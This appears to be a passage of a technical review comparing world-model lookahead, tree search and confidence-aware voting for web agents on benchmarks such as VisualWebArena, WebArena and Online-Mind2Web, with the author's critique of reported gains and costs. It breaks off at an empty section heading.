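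If the example follows the paper's scoring scale, an average of 0.8 is surprisingly high. Even with no "incorrect" judgments, at least 60% must have been "complete", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A purchase is rarely complete two clicks into a shop, so the scores are probably more useful for ranking actions than for measuring progress. In the main experiments, H was 1, so the scorer was given only one predicted change. Few actions complete a task in one step, so most averages probably fell between 0 and 0.5 and amounted to a vote on whether the action was on the right track.

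The world model can predict the kind of page that follows a click, but often not its contents. It can predict that a page of disks will list sizes and prices, but not which disk is cheapest or whether the shop has sold out. In Koh and colleagues' classifieds task, tree search found the post with a particular image by opening several posts. A world model would probably give similar descriptions of all those posts.

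### Results with GPT-4o

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on 233 VisualWebArena tasks that people had checked, 104 Mind2Web-Live tasks, and a sample of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. They ran every agent themselves. They couldn't run tree search on the two live benchmarks because the sites can't be reset.

| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
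| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | not possible | not possible |

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer gains 6 percentage points over the step-by-step agent, a relative improvement of 34.1%. A second table in the paper gives WebDreamer's score as 23.2%, which matches the breakdown by site. The two tables differ by one task, with 55 completed in one and 54 in the other. The step-by-step agent completed 41 tasks and tree search completed 61, so simulation achieved about two thirds of the gain from real exploration.

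WebDreamer's largest gain was 11 tasks out of 100, on Online-Mind2Web. On Mind2Web-Live it gained only five tasks out of 104, which could be chance. Still, all three comparisons showed a gain, and two of them were on live sites, where Zhang and colleagues' best-first search did no better than a step-by-step agent.

### What a simulated step costs in time

WebDreamer was much faster than tree search, though slower than acting step by step. These are average times and browser actions per VisualWebArena task, with GPT-4o in all three agents:

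| Site | Step-by-step | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 68.3 s, 3.4 actions | 183.6 s, 4.1 actions | 749.2 s, 9.9 actions |
| Forum | 83.5 s, 5.1 actions | 233.7 s, 5.2 actions | 972.1 s, 13.6 actions |
| Shop | 87.7 s, 4.5 actions | 179.4 s, 4.5 actions | 785.7 s, 11.4 actions |

Tree search used up to three times as many browser actions as the step-by-step agent but took nine to twelve times as long, so much of the delay must come from its model calls and from resetting the sandbox. WebDreamer needed hardly any extra browser actions and took two to three times as long as the step-by-step agent. Tree search took a little over four times as long as WebDreamer.

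The extra time also brought diminishing returns. WebDreamer took about 90 to 150 seconds more per task than the step-by-step agent and completed 13 or 14 more tasks. Tree search took another 570 to 740 seconds per task and completed six or seven more than WebDreamer. For someone waiting for a result, simulation is the better tradeoff, but WebDreamer's three or four minutes is still a long time for a task that takes about five clicks.

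### Re-ranking without a prediction

Unlike a step-by-step agent, WebDreamer considers several actions and predicts what each would do. To separate the effects of these two differences, Gu and colleagues removed the world model and had GPT-4o score the candidate actions directly. On the shop tasks, this re-ranking did slightly better than acting step by step but much worse than the full agent. Removing the filter in step 2 also lowered the score, because simulating irrelevant actions added noise.

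*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) points out a weakness in comparisons of this kind, because removing the simulation also removes text from the scorer's prompt. With the world model, the scorer reads a paragraph about each candidate instead of only something like "click Electronics". The longer text might help by spelling out what a link with that label usually leads to, even if the prediction adds nothing the scorer didn't already have. To test this, the paper keeps the planner fixed and varies only the note that the scorer reads about each candidate.

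The objection applies to Gu and colleagues' ablation, so it can't establish that the predictions themselves produce the gain. Their experiments with different world models are better evidence, because the scorer in those experiments always reads the same kind of description.

### Why looking further ahead did worse

WebDreamer can simulate more than one step. After predicting the page that follows an action, the model proposes a next action on that page and predicts its result. Gu and colleagues tested horizons of one, two and three steps on the Online-Mind2Web sample. All three beat the step-by-step agent, but the one-step horizon performed best.

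The WebDreamer paper traces the decline to the imagined actions. When the model chooses the second action, it tends to pick one that would help with the task, whether or not the predicted page offers it. Suppose the agent is looking for a disk and the simulation starts with the wrong link, "Office Products". The predicted page lists paper, pens and printers. The model then imagines clicking "Storage disks", which is not on that page, and predicts a page full of disks. The wrong branch and the right one then end on similar pages, so the scorer has little basis for preferring either.

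A longer horizon gives the simulation more chances to repair a bad first choice in this way. Real tree search doesn't have this problem, because the browser can't click on a link that isn't there. The scoring prompt includes a warning that the predicted changes may be unrealistic, but the scorer would have to detect an impossible second click using only a short description of what changed on the page.

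*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes a related trade-off. In an ablation by Gu and colleagues, short descriptions of the changes to a page were about as useful for scoring actions as full predictions of its code, but only over short horizons. The short descriptions deteriorated fastest as the horizon grew. The survey also reports that world models can predict single steps in simple text games almost perfectly, but longer simulations accumulate errors and diverge from reality, especially in open-ended settings such as online shops.

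Simulating only one step loses less than one might expect, since the first step also produced most of the gain when Koh and colleagues searched real pages.

### Dreamer-7B: a small model that only predicts pages

Calling GPT-4o several times for every click is slow and expensive, so Gu and colleagues trained a smaller model to make the predictions. A program collected the training data by taking random actions on live pages, starting from addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It mostly clicked (84% of the final data), but also hovered, typed and chose menu options. It was more likely to choose elements that had just appeared, such as a button in a menu it had opened, so that some actions depended on earlier ones.

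The program saved a screenshot before and after each action, and Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model that reads images, described the difference. Filtering out failed actions, blocked pages and potentially harmful content left about 3.1 million examples from 1.2 million web addresses. The researchers used these examples to fine-tune Qwen2-VL-7B, a model about a tenth of the size, and called the result Dreamer-7B.

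In the following comparison only the world model changes.

| World model | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step agent) | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, untrained | 21.0% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |

Simulation with the untrained small model did not help on two of the three benchmarks. After training, the same model helped the agent complete 11 more tasks on VisualWebArena, four more on Online-Mind2Web and five more on Mind2Web-Live. The scorer read a paragraph about each candidate in both cases, so the extra text alone can't explain the difference. The content of the predictions probably matters, although training may also have made the descriptions shorter and easier to judge. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's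 prediction included irrelevant changes to the address and interface, while Dreamer-7B described only the information that would appear.

Gu and colleagues then trained three specialised versions, one for each VisualWebArena site, on 25,000 further examples from that site, leaving out searches that appeared in the test tasks. These versions reached 23.2% overall, the same as GPT-4o in that table. They beat GPT-4o only on the classifieds site, by one task, although the paper describes them as surpassing it. The extra training did not change the score on the forum. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the forum's long, text-heavy pages, which a 7-billion-parameter model struggles to read and where clicks change little besides the text in view.

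The WebDreamer paper also includes a direct test of world models, with 141 pages from 44 tasks, each with one correct action and at least one wrong one. A world model gets a pair right if its predictions lead the scorer to rate the correct action at least as high as the wrong one. Dreamer-7B was right on 88.5% of pairs and GPT-4o on 87.1%. The test is lenient because ties count as correct. A world model that led the scorer to rate every action the same would get 100%. Still, across the world models tested on both, the share of tasks with no misranked action had a correlation of 0.85 with success on real tasks in Mind2Web-Live.

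Dreamer-7B replaces only one part of the agent. GPT-4o still scores the predictions, so the running cost falls but doesn't disappear.

### Chae and colleagues: can models predict pages at all?

In the same months, Chae, Kim and colleagues built a similar agent from a more pessimistic starting point in *Web Agents with World Models* (2024), which appeared at ICLR in 2025. They first tested whether language models can predict the result of a click.

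One test used recordings of people completing 100 WebArena tasks. A model saw a page and the correct action, then had to choose between the real next page and a similar-looking page from the same recording. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly 54.75% of the time on average, far less often than people did. Guessing would give 50%.

The test is harder than what WebDreamer has to do, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict WebDreamer's premise. The wrong page came from the same attempt and closely resembled the right one, so telling them apart took more than the rough idea of the next page that is enough to choose between "Electronics" and "Office Products".

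Chae and colleagues also measured how much accurate predictions would help. GPT-4o picked the correct action from ten candidates 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the real page that each action led to. This gain of 20 percentage points is roughly the most that a perfect world model could add to a single choice by GPT-4o.

Another agent follows the same propose, predict and score sequence as WebDreamer, with a world model trained for the test sites. GPT-4o-mini attempted 870 invented tasks on WebArena's sites, which produced 14,000 examples, each with a page, an action and the next page. A program matched the elements of each pair of pages and listed what the action had added, deleted or updated. A language model turned each list into a short description, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to write that description from the old page and the action.

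The agent completed more tasks when its world model was trained to write a short description of the next page instead of the entire page. On 200 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the base model, it completed 22.0% with the short-description model and 14.5% with the full-page model. It completed 18.0% with no predictions and 17.5% with predictions from GPT-4o-mini without this training. The short-description model therefore gained eight tasks over using no predictions, while the other two models did worse than no predictions.

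On the full WebArena set with GPT-4o, simulation raised the score from 12.8% to 16.6%. The gain of 3.8 percentage points is slightly smaller than the 4.2 points from Koh and colleagues' tree search. Chae and colleagues emphasise their larger relative gain (29.7% against 28.0%), which is due to their agent's lower starting score.

Chae and colleagues' agent had a clearer advantage in time, taking 140.3 seconds per task compared with 748.3 for tree search. They also report that tree search cost 6.8 times as much in model fees, which they attribute to its use of images. Their agent saves this money by reading pages as text, and a tree search that read text would save it too.

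The gains varied by site. With GPT-4o-mini, simulation nearly doubled the score on the map, from 11.6% to 22.3%, but barely changed it on the shop, where it rose from 18.8% to 19.3%. Chae and colleagues suggest that search results in a shop vary too much for a world model to learn. Their review of 50 wrong predictions fits this explanation. In 42% of them, the model invented content, such as products that the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a control works, for example predicting that a search would succeed when the box still contained the previous query. A further 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

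### The same method with newer base models

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt WebDreamer in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* and ran it with Chinese models released after GPT-4o. Each set has so few tasks that the counts are more informative than the percentages.

| Base model | Tasks | Step-by-step | WebDreamer | Extra tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | VisualWebArena (233) | 22.7% | 22.7% | 0 |
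| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Online-Mind2Web (300) | 12.7% | 14.7% | 6 |
| GLM-4.5V | Classifieds site (56) | 21.4% | 33.9% | 7 |
| GLM-4.6V | Forum (63) | 7.9% | 12.7% | 3 |

On the VisualWebArena tasks, Qwen3-VL-Plus without simulation did about as well as GPT-4o with it. Adding simulation to Qwen3-VL-Plus did not improve its results, perhaps because a better base model already avoids the mistakes that simulation would catch. The results with the two GLM models are more favourable to WebDreamer, but they come from much smaller sets of tasks.

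WebDreamer always executes the best of its candidates, even if all of them look bad. WAC, an agent by Shen and colleagues, sets a minimum score. If no candidate reaches it, the base model receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions, up to a fixed number of rounds. The base model can also ask the world model for advice before it proposes anything. WAC completed four more tasks than WebDreamer on each of the two benchmarks, with success rates of 24.5% and 16.0%. In the ablation on the classifieds site, each of the two additions increased the number of completed tasks by one.

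On the classifieds site, a variant of WAC that began with a single proposal and relied on the judge's feedback did as well as the full version. This suggests that an agent may not need to sample many actions, but one site with 56 tasks is weak evidence.

### WebWorld: better as a source of training data

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger set of world models at Alibaba. They collected 1.06 million trajectories from the open web using random crawlers, agents that set their own goals, and agents that carried out assigned tasks. The models have 8 to 32 billion parameters, predict the next page's full accessibility tree, and can continue a simulation for more than 30 steps. On the researchers' own test of factual accuracy, judged by GPT-4o, the largest model scored 71.0 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 71.3.

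They then used WebWorld for WebDreamer-style lookahead on the small simulated tasks of MiniWoB++ and had a separate model judge the predicted pages.

| World model | Judge | How the judge rates predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | One at a time | 63.8% |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | One at a time | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o | In pairs | 64.5% |
| WebWorld | GPT-4o | In pairs | 65.5% |
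| WebWorld | GPT-5 | In pairs | 67.5% |

The paper gives a standard error of 1.9 points for GPT-4o's score of 64.3%, so only the last row is distinguishable from noise. The biggest improvement, 2.0 points, came from replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the judge. Replacing GPT-5 with WebWorld as the world model added 1.0 point. Running Monte Carlo tree search inside the simulator gave 65.4%, no better than a single step of comparison.

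Training agents on simulated data had a larger effect. Xiao and colleagues took a specific task, such as booking a flight to London on a given date, and removed the details, leaving only the goal of booking a flight. An agent pursued this vague goal inside the simulator. A model then rewrote the result as a specific task that could be completed on the simulated site, the agent attempted that task, and the researchers kept the successful attempts. After training on 8,000 such trajectories, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.4% to 59.3% on MiniWoB++. On WebArena, it rose from 9.8% to 20.7%, and Qwen3-14B rose from 15.1% to 24.3%.

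Xiao and colleagues conclude from this contrast that world models are more valuable for making training data than for lookahead. Their evidence that world models make useful training data is good, and other work supports it. Li and colleagues describe several projects in which agents trained partly or wholly in simulated environments improved on real benchmarks. The evidence that this use is more valuable than lookahead is weaker. The training gains are for small models that started with low scores, while the agent in the lookahead test scored 64.3% before any help, the same as GPT-4o. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same agent. MiniWoB++ tasks also take about four steps, so a wrong turn does little harm and there is little to look ahead to. Xiao and colleagues didn't report a lookahead test on WebArena, where tasks are longer.

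The researchers found that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic results that suit whatever the agent has just done. This would hurt any lookahead agent, because the judge can't tell a bad action from a good one if both appear to succeed. An agent in training can tolerate some of this, since the researchers discard failed attempts and train on many examples, but a lookahead agent relies on the prediction when it chooses an action.

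### An exact simulator that agents use badly

WebDreamer always simulates every candidate action. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, instead let the model choose at each step whether to act in the real environment or try the action in a simulator and add the result to its history.

Four of the tests were interactive tasks, four used questions about images, and none used websites. The interactive tasks were crossing a frozen grid without falling in, finding a place in a 3D house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. For the image questions, a video generator produced the simulated scenes.

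The results below are averages over the four interactive tasks.

| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Cases in which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
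| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to a perfect simulator, one did the same, and the two GPT-5 models improved by a point or two. On the image questions, seven models used the simulator in fewer than 10% of cases, and GPT-5 never used it. Qian and colleagues describe simulator use as low in general, but on the interactive tasks four models called it more than half the time.

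The failures fell into three groups: models simulated at the wrong moments or made vague requests, misread the results, or failed to turn them into a decision. In the interactive tasks, many got stuck planning and simulating the same moves repeatedly. Success fell as the number of simulator calls rose, although part of that pattern must come from difficult cases, which probably prompt more calls. Requiring a simulation before every action lowered performance further.

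Because the interactive simulator was exact, these losses came from the models handling accurate information about the future poorly. That is a serious problem for designs that offer a simulator as an optional tool, but it applies less directly to WebDreamer, where the program decides what to simulate, separate prompts score each result, and the simulations don't pile up in the agent's history. Qian and colleagues recommend that an agent propose several possibilities, simulate each one and choose among the results, which is close to what WebDreamer does.

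Only the two best models in the table gained. GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen grid and from 6% to 14% on Sokoban. Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of cost and tested only models older than those now in use, so the general reluctance they found may not hold for current models.

### A positive result on WebShop, and what no test has measured

Lookahead also had a clear success in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026), which tested it on the simulated shop WebShop with five candidates per step and a world model trained to predict the next page. The agent makes seven model calls per step, compared with one for a ReAct agent. Qwen3-8B rose from 14.5% to 24.0%, and GPT-4o from 19.0% to 26.0%.

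A second world model, trained to preserve the consequences that matter for choosing an action, raised these scores to 25.5% and 26.5%. The extra gain is small, but the training addresses a weakness in page prediction, which is that a prediction can match most of a page's text and still omit the detail that decides the next click, such as a size being out of stock.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem by changing the training data. Most recordings of web browsing contain only the action taken on each page, so a model trained on them has no examples of what other actions would have done. The paper instead uses branching data, which includes several actions from the same page, so that the model can learn to distinguish their results.

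WebShop's pages share one template, so they are much easier to predict than the open web. The agents tested on it also started from low scores, as GPT-4o did in Gu and colleagues' tests. Across these studies, lookahead helped most when the base model often chose badly and the world model had trained on pages like those in the test. It helped least when the base model was already strong or the tasks were short. Lookahead may therefore still help on long tasks despite WebWorld's small gains, but it may not help models much stronger than GPT-4o.

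Gu and colleagues proposed simulation largely because live sites have many irreversible actions, but none of the tests measured whether it makes agents safer. The benchmarks count completed tasks, not mistaken orders or messages. An agent could be safer with simulation even if it completed no more tasks. Li and colleagues describe a design aimed at safety, in which the world model checks a single proposed action and the agent goes ahead only if the predicted outcome is good. This check is only as reliable as the prediction, and a world model as optimistic as WebWorld would probably approve the wrong order.

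## CATTS: sampling and voting on each action

A simpler alternative to predicting pages is to sample the same decision many times and execute the most common answer. Koh and colleagues' tree search shortlists actions this way, but then opens the resulting pages. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a web agent gains from using extra computation only to choose actions, without visiting or simulating pages in advance.

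### Sampling one decision many times

The ReAct agent is built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It reads a cleaned version of the page's HTML and has eight actions, including clicking, typing, scrolling, going back and ending the attempt. Like WebOperator, the program rejects invalid actions and gives the model up to five retries. It also rejects repeats of an action that had no effect.

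At each step, the program samples N actions from the same prompt, groups the equivalent ones and executes the action with the largest group. If n(a) samples fall into the group for action a, its share of the vote is p(a) = n(a) / N. With N = 1, this is an ordinary step-by-step agent. These are the results on WebArena-Lite, averaged over three runs:

| Samples per step | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
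|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million |

With ten samples per action, the agent completed about seven more of the 165 tasks than with one, but used almost ten times as many tokens. Using twenty samples did not increase the number of completed tasks further. Most of the tokens are page text, which is counted again for every sample.

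Voting made the agent worse on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. Its success rate fell from 22.6% to 15.1% as the number of samples rose, a loss of about 22 of the 300 tasks. Lee and colleagues ran this benchmark only once, but a second method, DeepConf, also declined with more samples. DeepConf uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own words to drop low-confidence samples and weight the remaining votes. Its best version completed 24.7% of the tasks with three samples, 20.7% with five and 20.0% with ten, while its token use rose from 465,000 to 1.7 million per task.

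One possible reason is that voting favours the action the model proposes most often. If that action is wrong, such as scrolling when the link is on another page, taking more samples makes the agent choose it more consistently. A single sample sometimes avoids the mistake by chance.

### Equivalent actions in different words

Voting works badly if the program counts equivalent actions separately. Suppose three of ten samples end the attempt with the answer "N/A", three end it with "Not found", and four click "Next page". If the program compares exact text, the click wins with four votes, although six samples would have ended the attempt.

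To prevent this, another model call groups typed text, searches and final answers with the same intent. It is prompted to keep actions separate when in doubt, so a search for "apple store" isn't grouped with one for "apple id login".

Lee and colleagues tested the grouping on 341 tasks from Go-Browse, whose data WebOperator also uses. Without grouping, the agent completed 83.3% of the tasks with one sample, 81.8% with 16 and 80.1% with 32. With grouping, it completed 84.5% with eight samples and 82.1% with 16. The paper overstates this result by describing it as a return to normal scaling. With grouping, the agent completed only four more tasks with eight samples than it had with one, and with 16 it did worse than with one.

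### The arbiter

Voting can't settle a decision when the samples are split almost evenly between actions, so Lee and colleagues added an arbiter. Like AgentOccam's judge, the arbiter is another call to the same model, which picks one of the proposed actions. The model is given one candidate from each group and instructed to make progress towards the goal and avoid repeating failed actions.

On average, the arbiter helped very little. With five samples per step, the agent completed 42.8% of WebArena-Lite tasks using the arbiter and 42.4% using voting. Calling the arbiter ten times per step and taking the majority of its choices raised the score to 44.6%, but calling it 20 times lowered it to 42.0%. A method that refines the candidates over several rounds, with up to 80 calls per step, did no better than these simpler methods. Plan-and-Act agents also plateaued, completing 43.2% of tasks with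 eight samples per step and 43.0% with 16.

The small average difference between the arbiter and voting combines losses on easy decisions with gains on contested ones. When the researchers grouped tasks by how much the samples disagreed, the arbiter did 4.4 percentage points worse than voting on the group with the least disagreement and 4.1 to 5.6 points better on the other three.

In one task, the agent had to find the "Meat Substitutes" category of an online grocery. The category was further down the page, and nine of ten samples proposed scrolling. The arbiter instead chose the remaining candidate, a click on "Pantry Staples", and the attempt failed.

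In 495 runs with the arbiter, the agent succeeded 46.9% of the time when the arbiter never overruled a near-unanimous vote, 35.0% when it did so at least once, and 29.6% when it did so at least twice. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but overruling may not have caused all the extra failures, because longer runs contain more votes to overrule and are also more likely to fail for other reasons.

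### Entropy and margin

To decide when to call the arbiter, the program needs a number for disagreement. Lee and colleagues use two, both computed from the shares of the vote:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Δ = p(first) − p(second)

H is the entropy, which is 0 when all samples agree and grows as the votes spread over more actions. Δ is the margin between the two most popular actions, which is 1 when all samples agree and 0 when the top two tie.

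| Votes among ten samples | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

The second vote's entropy is close to the maximum for three actions, ln 3 ≈ 1.10. In the paper's experiments, failed attempts had higher entropy and lower margins than successful ones throughout, and the gap widened at later steps. On WebArena-Lite, about 40% of the votes were unanimous and roughly half were clearly divided.

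### The CATTS rule

CATTS, short for Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling, calls the arbiter only when the vote is uncertain. The uncertainty U is either the entropy H or 1 − Δ, and τ is a threshold:

- If U ≤ τ, the agent executes the action with the most votes.
- If U > τ, the arbiter chooses.

With the margin version and τ = 0.5, a vote of 9 to 1 has U = 0.2, so the agent follows the majority. A vote of 4, 3 and 3 has U = 0.9 and goes to the arbiter.

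| Method | WebArena-Lite | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% | 96,000 |
| Majority vote, ten samples | 43.2% | 920,000 |
| Arbiter at every step, ten samples | 44.0% | 762,000 |
| CATTS with entropy, τ = 0.2 | 47.9% | 745,000 |
| CATTS with margin, best τ | 47.9% | 405,000 |

On Online-Mind2Web, CATTS completed 32.0% of the tasks, 9.4 percentage points above the 22.6% from which majority voting declined.

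The paper compares the 405,000 tokens in the last row with the 920,000 for majority voting and reports a saving of 56%. The rule alone can't save that much, because the program has to collect all ten votes before it can measure their disagreement, so CATTS can skip only the arbiter's single call. The 405,000 probably belongs to a version with five samples, for which the paper's table of thresholds also lists 47.9%. If so, the saving is about 12%, because majority voting with five samples used 460,000 tokens.

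### How much the rule adds

Lee and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 on the same 165 tasks they used for their reported results, and their headline score comes from the best threshold. Averaged over all seven, CATTS completed 45.6% of the tasks, which is 2.4 percentage points, or about four tasks, more than majority voting with ten samples.

The scores for individual thresholds also seem to come from single runs, because each matches a whole number of tasks out of 165, which an average of three runs usually wouldn't. The scores at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 give an idea of how much such runs vary. With five samples, 1 − Δ can only be 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so both thresholds send the same votes to the arbiter. Yet they scored 45.5% and 47.9%, a difference of four tasks.

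The best result with entropy has a similar problem. With ten samples, the smallest possible disagreement is a vote of 9 to 1, whose entropy is 0.33. A threshold of 0.2 therefore sends every vote that isn't unanimous to the arbiter, including the grocery vote that CATTS should have left alone. When the vote is unanimous, the arbiter has only one candidate, so calling it makes no difference. If the program used the formula as printed, this version of CATTS would choose its actions the same way as an agent that calls the arbiter at every step. The gap between 47.9% and 44.0% would then be due to chance, and the nearly equal token counts are consistent with that.

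The margin version does protect lopsided votes, and the tests on other models used it. With Qwen3.5-122B and five samples, majority voting scored 34.5%, the same as a single sample. The arbiter scored 35.8%, and CATTS with τ = 0.5 scored 40.6%, ten tasks more than voting. These scores also look like single runs. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, averaged over three runs, CATTS scored 44.0%, the arbiter 43.2% and voting 42.2%. The ranking is the same with all three models, so using the arbiter selectively probably helps a little, but the gain measured over repeated runs is closer to two points than five.

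The paper argues that users can find a good threshold with few examples. In 200 simulated rounds, the researchers chose τ on a random tenth of the tasks. With entropy, the chosen threshold scored about one point below the best one on average. But they measured that gap on the whole benchmark, including the tasks used to choose τ, and reused the same noisy runs each time. The result shows that most thresholds scored about the same on these tasks, but it gives users little indication of how much CATTS will add on a new site.

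### A stronger judge and fewer samples

The arbiter in CATTS is the same model as the agent, so it may share the agent's misunderstandings. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge matters for agents that type commands into a terminal. A small model, TMAX-9B, proposed eight commands at each step, and a judge chose one before any were run.

| Judge | Tasks completed |
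|---|---|
| None (one command sampled) | 50.0% |
| TMAX-9B, all candidates at once | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, candidates in pairs | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments, in pairs | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all candidates at once | 68.0% |

The proposals were often good enough, since a strong judge gained 18 points by choosing among the same eight candidates. When the model judged its own proposals, it found few of the good ones. Comparing the candidates in pairs helped, but eight candidates make 28 pairs, and the judge wrote about 126,000 tokens per task, compared with 600 when it judged the whole list at once.

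In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found smaller gains with larger models on similar tasks. A stronger judge raised the score of K2-Horizon, a model with 375 billion parameters, from 73.3% to 77.9%, and that of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B from 47.5% to 55.2%. The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer steps because the judge rejected empty or repeated commands, but the models still wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens. One of the two judges, Kimi-K3, completes about 88% of these tasks by itself, so anyone who can afford to call it at every step would probably do better to let it act than to have it choose among a weaker model's proposals.

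Bhandari and colleagues suggest sampling only at some steps but leave open how to choose them. CATTS only partly addresses this because it still samples every candidate before deciding whether to call the arbiter. *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) makes the sampling itself selective. Its program draws two actions and stops if they agree. Otherwise, it draws more, up to a limit of four or eight, until one action has at least 75% of the votes.

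On 30 household tasks in a text game, with a three-billion-parameter model, this method used 16.3 calls per task, compared with 46.9 for a fixed vote of eight. Both completed 36.7% of the tasks. The step-by-step agent completed the same share with 5.9 calls per task, so voting added computation without improving the completion rate.

### Judging an action before its result

Like AgentOccam's judge, voting and the arbiter choose without information about where the actions lead. More votes only measure the model's guess more precisely. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that longer reasoning before an action has the same limit, because it adds no new information from the environment.

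Kang and colleagues found this limit in their judge even after training. About two thirds of its clear mistakes were about what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment.

Agreement among samples is also unreliable when the model has misread the instruction. All ten samples may then propose the same wrong click, and CATTS would treat the step as easy. Its rule also ignores whether an action can be undone, so it would treat the step as easy even if all ten samples agreed to place the wrong order. Lee and colleagues note that their agents rarely recovered from a wrong choice at a decisive step.

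Repeating a whole attempt does produce new information, because the agent visits pages each time. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies selective computation to whole attempts. Its agent answers difficult research questions and states its confidence from 0 to 100 at the end. If its confidence is below a threshold, the agent tries again, up to ten times. The researchers chose the threshold using a separate set of questions.

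gpt-oss-120b, the base model in the main CATTS tests, answered 33.8% of questions in the BrowseComp benchmark correctly with one attempt. Taking the majority answer of ten attempts raised this to 47.5%. The best version of BrowseConf, which shows the model its earlier low-confidence answers and asks for a different one, reached 54.5% with an average of 3.9 attempts. The model's stated confidence was far too high, but answers given with higher confidence were still more often correct. Retrying does no harm on these questions because they only require searching and reading.

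## Frontier models on browser benchmarks in 2026

Tree search, lookahead and voting helped most when the base model often chose the wrong action. The strongest models of late 2026 make this mistake far less often, and on some short browser tasks search can improve almost nothing. These models still fail more than half of the longest and most realistic tasks, but often for reasons that trying extra clicks wouldn't fix.

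### Six agents on live sites in early 2025

Xue and colleagues tested six agents on the 300 live-site tasks of Online-Mind2Web in early 2025, as the stronger models were being released. Each agent started on the right site, with instructions in its prompt not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every attempt.

Four of the agents completed between 28% and 31% of the tasks. One of these was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, and the three newer ones did no better. Of the other two, Claude Computer Use 3.7, Anthropic's agent for controlling a computer, completed 56.3%, and OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3%. The previous version of Anthropic's agent, built on Claude 3.5, had completed 29.0%, so the change of base model coincided with a gain of 27 percentage points. By comparison, tree search added 7.5 points to GPT-4o's score on VisualWebArena.

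Operator explored a good deal without any published search algorithm. On the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and it spent up to 44 minutes on difficult ones. It rechecked the task's requirements and corrected missing filters without prompting. The other agents took about as many steps as people, but they tended to commit to one route and get stuck. Like a tree search, Operator used extra actions on the real site to raise its success rate, but the model decided when to explore and did so within a single trajectory.

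Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors, and navigation for 19.6%. A wrong filter produces a normal-looking page of results, so a value function would have to check the filter settings against the instruction to give that branch a lower score.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* later ran newer models on the same benchmark inside two simpler agent programs. The best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in SeeAct, and the whole run cost $171. That is 19 points below Operator, although GPT-5 is the newer model. The two studies differ in more than the agent program, but the gap is another sign of how much a score depends on the program around the model.

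### A newer model against an older one with search

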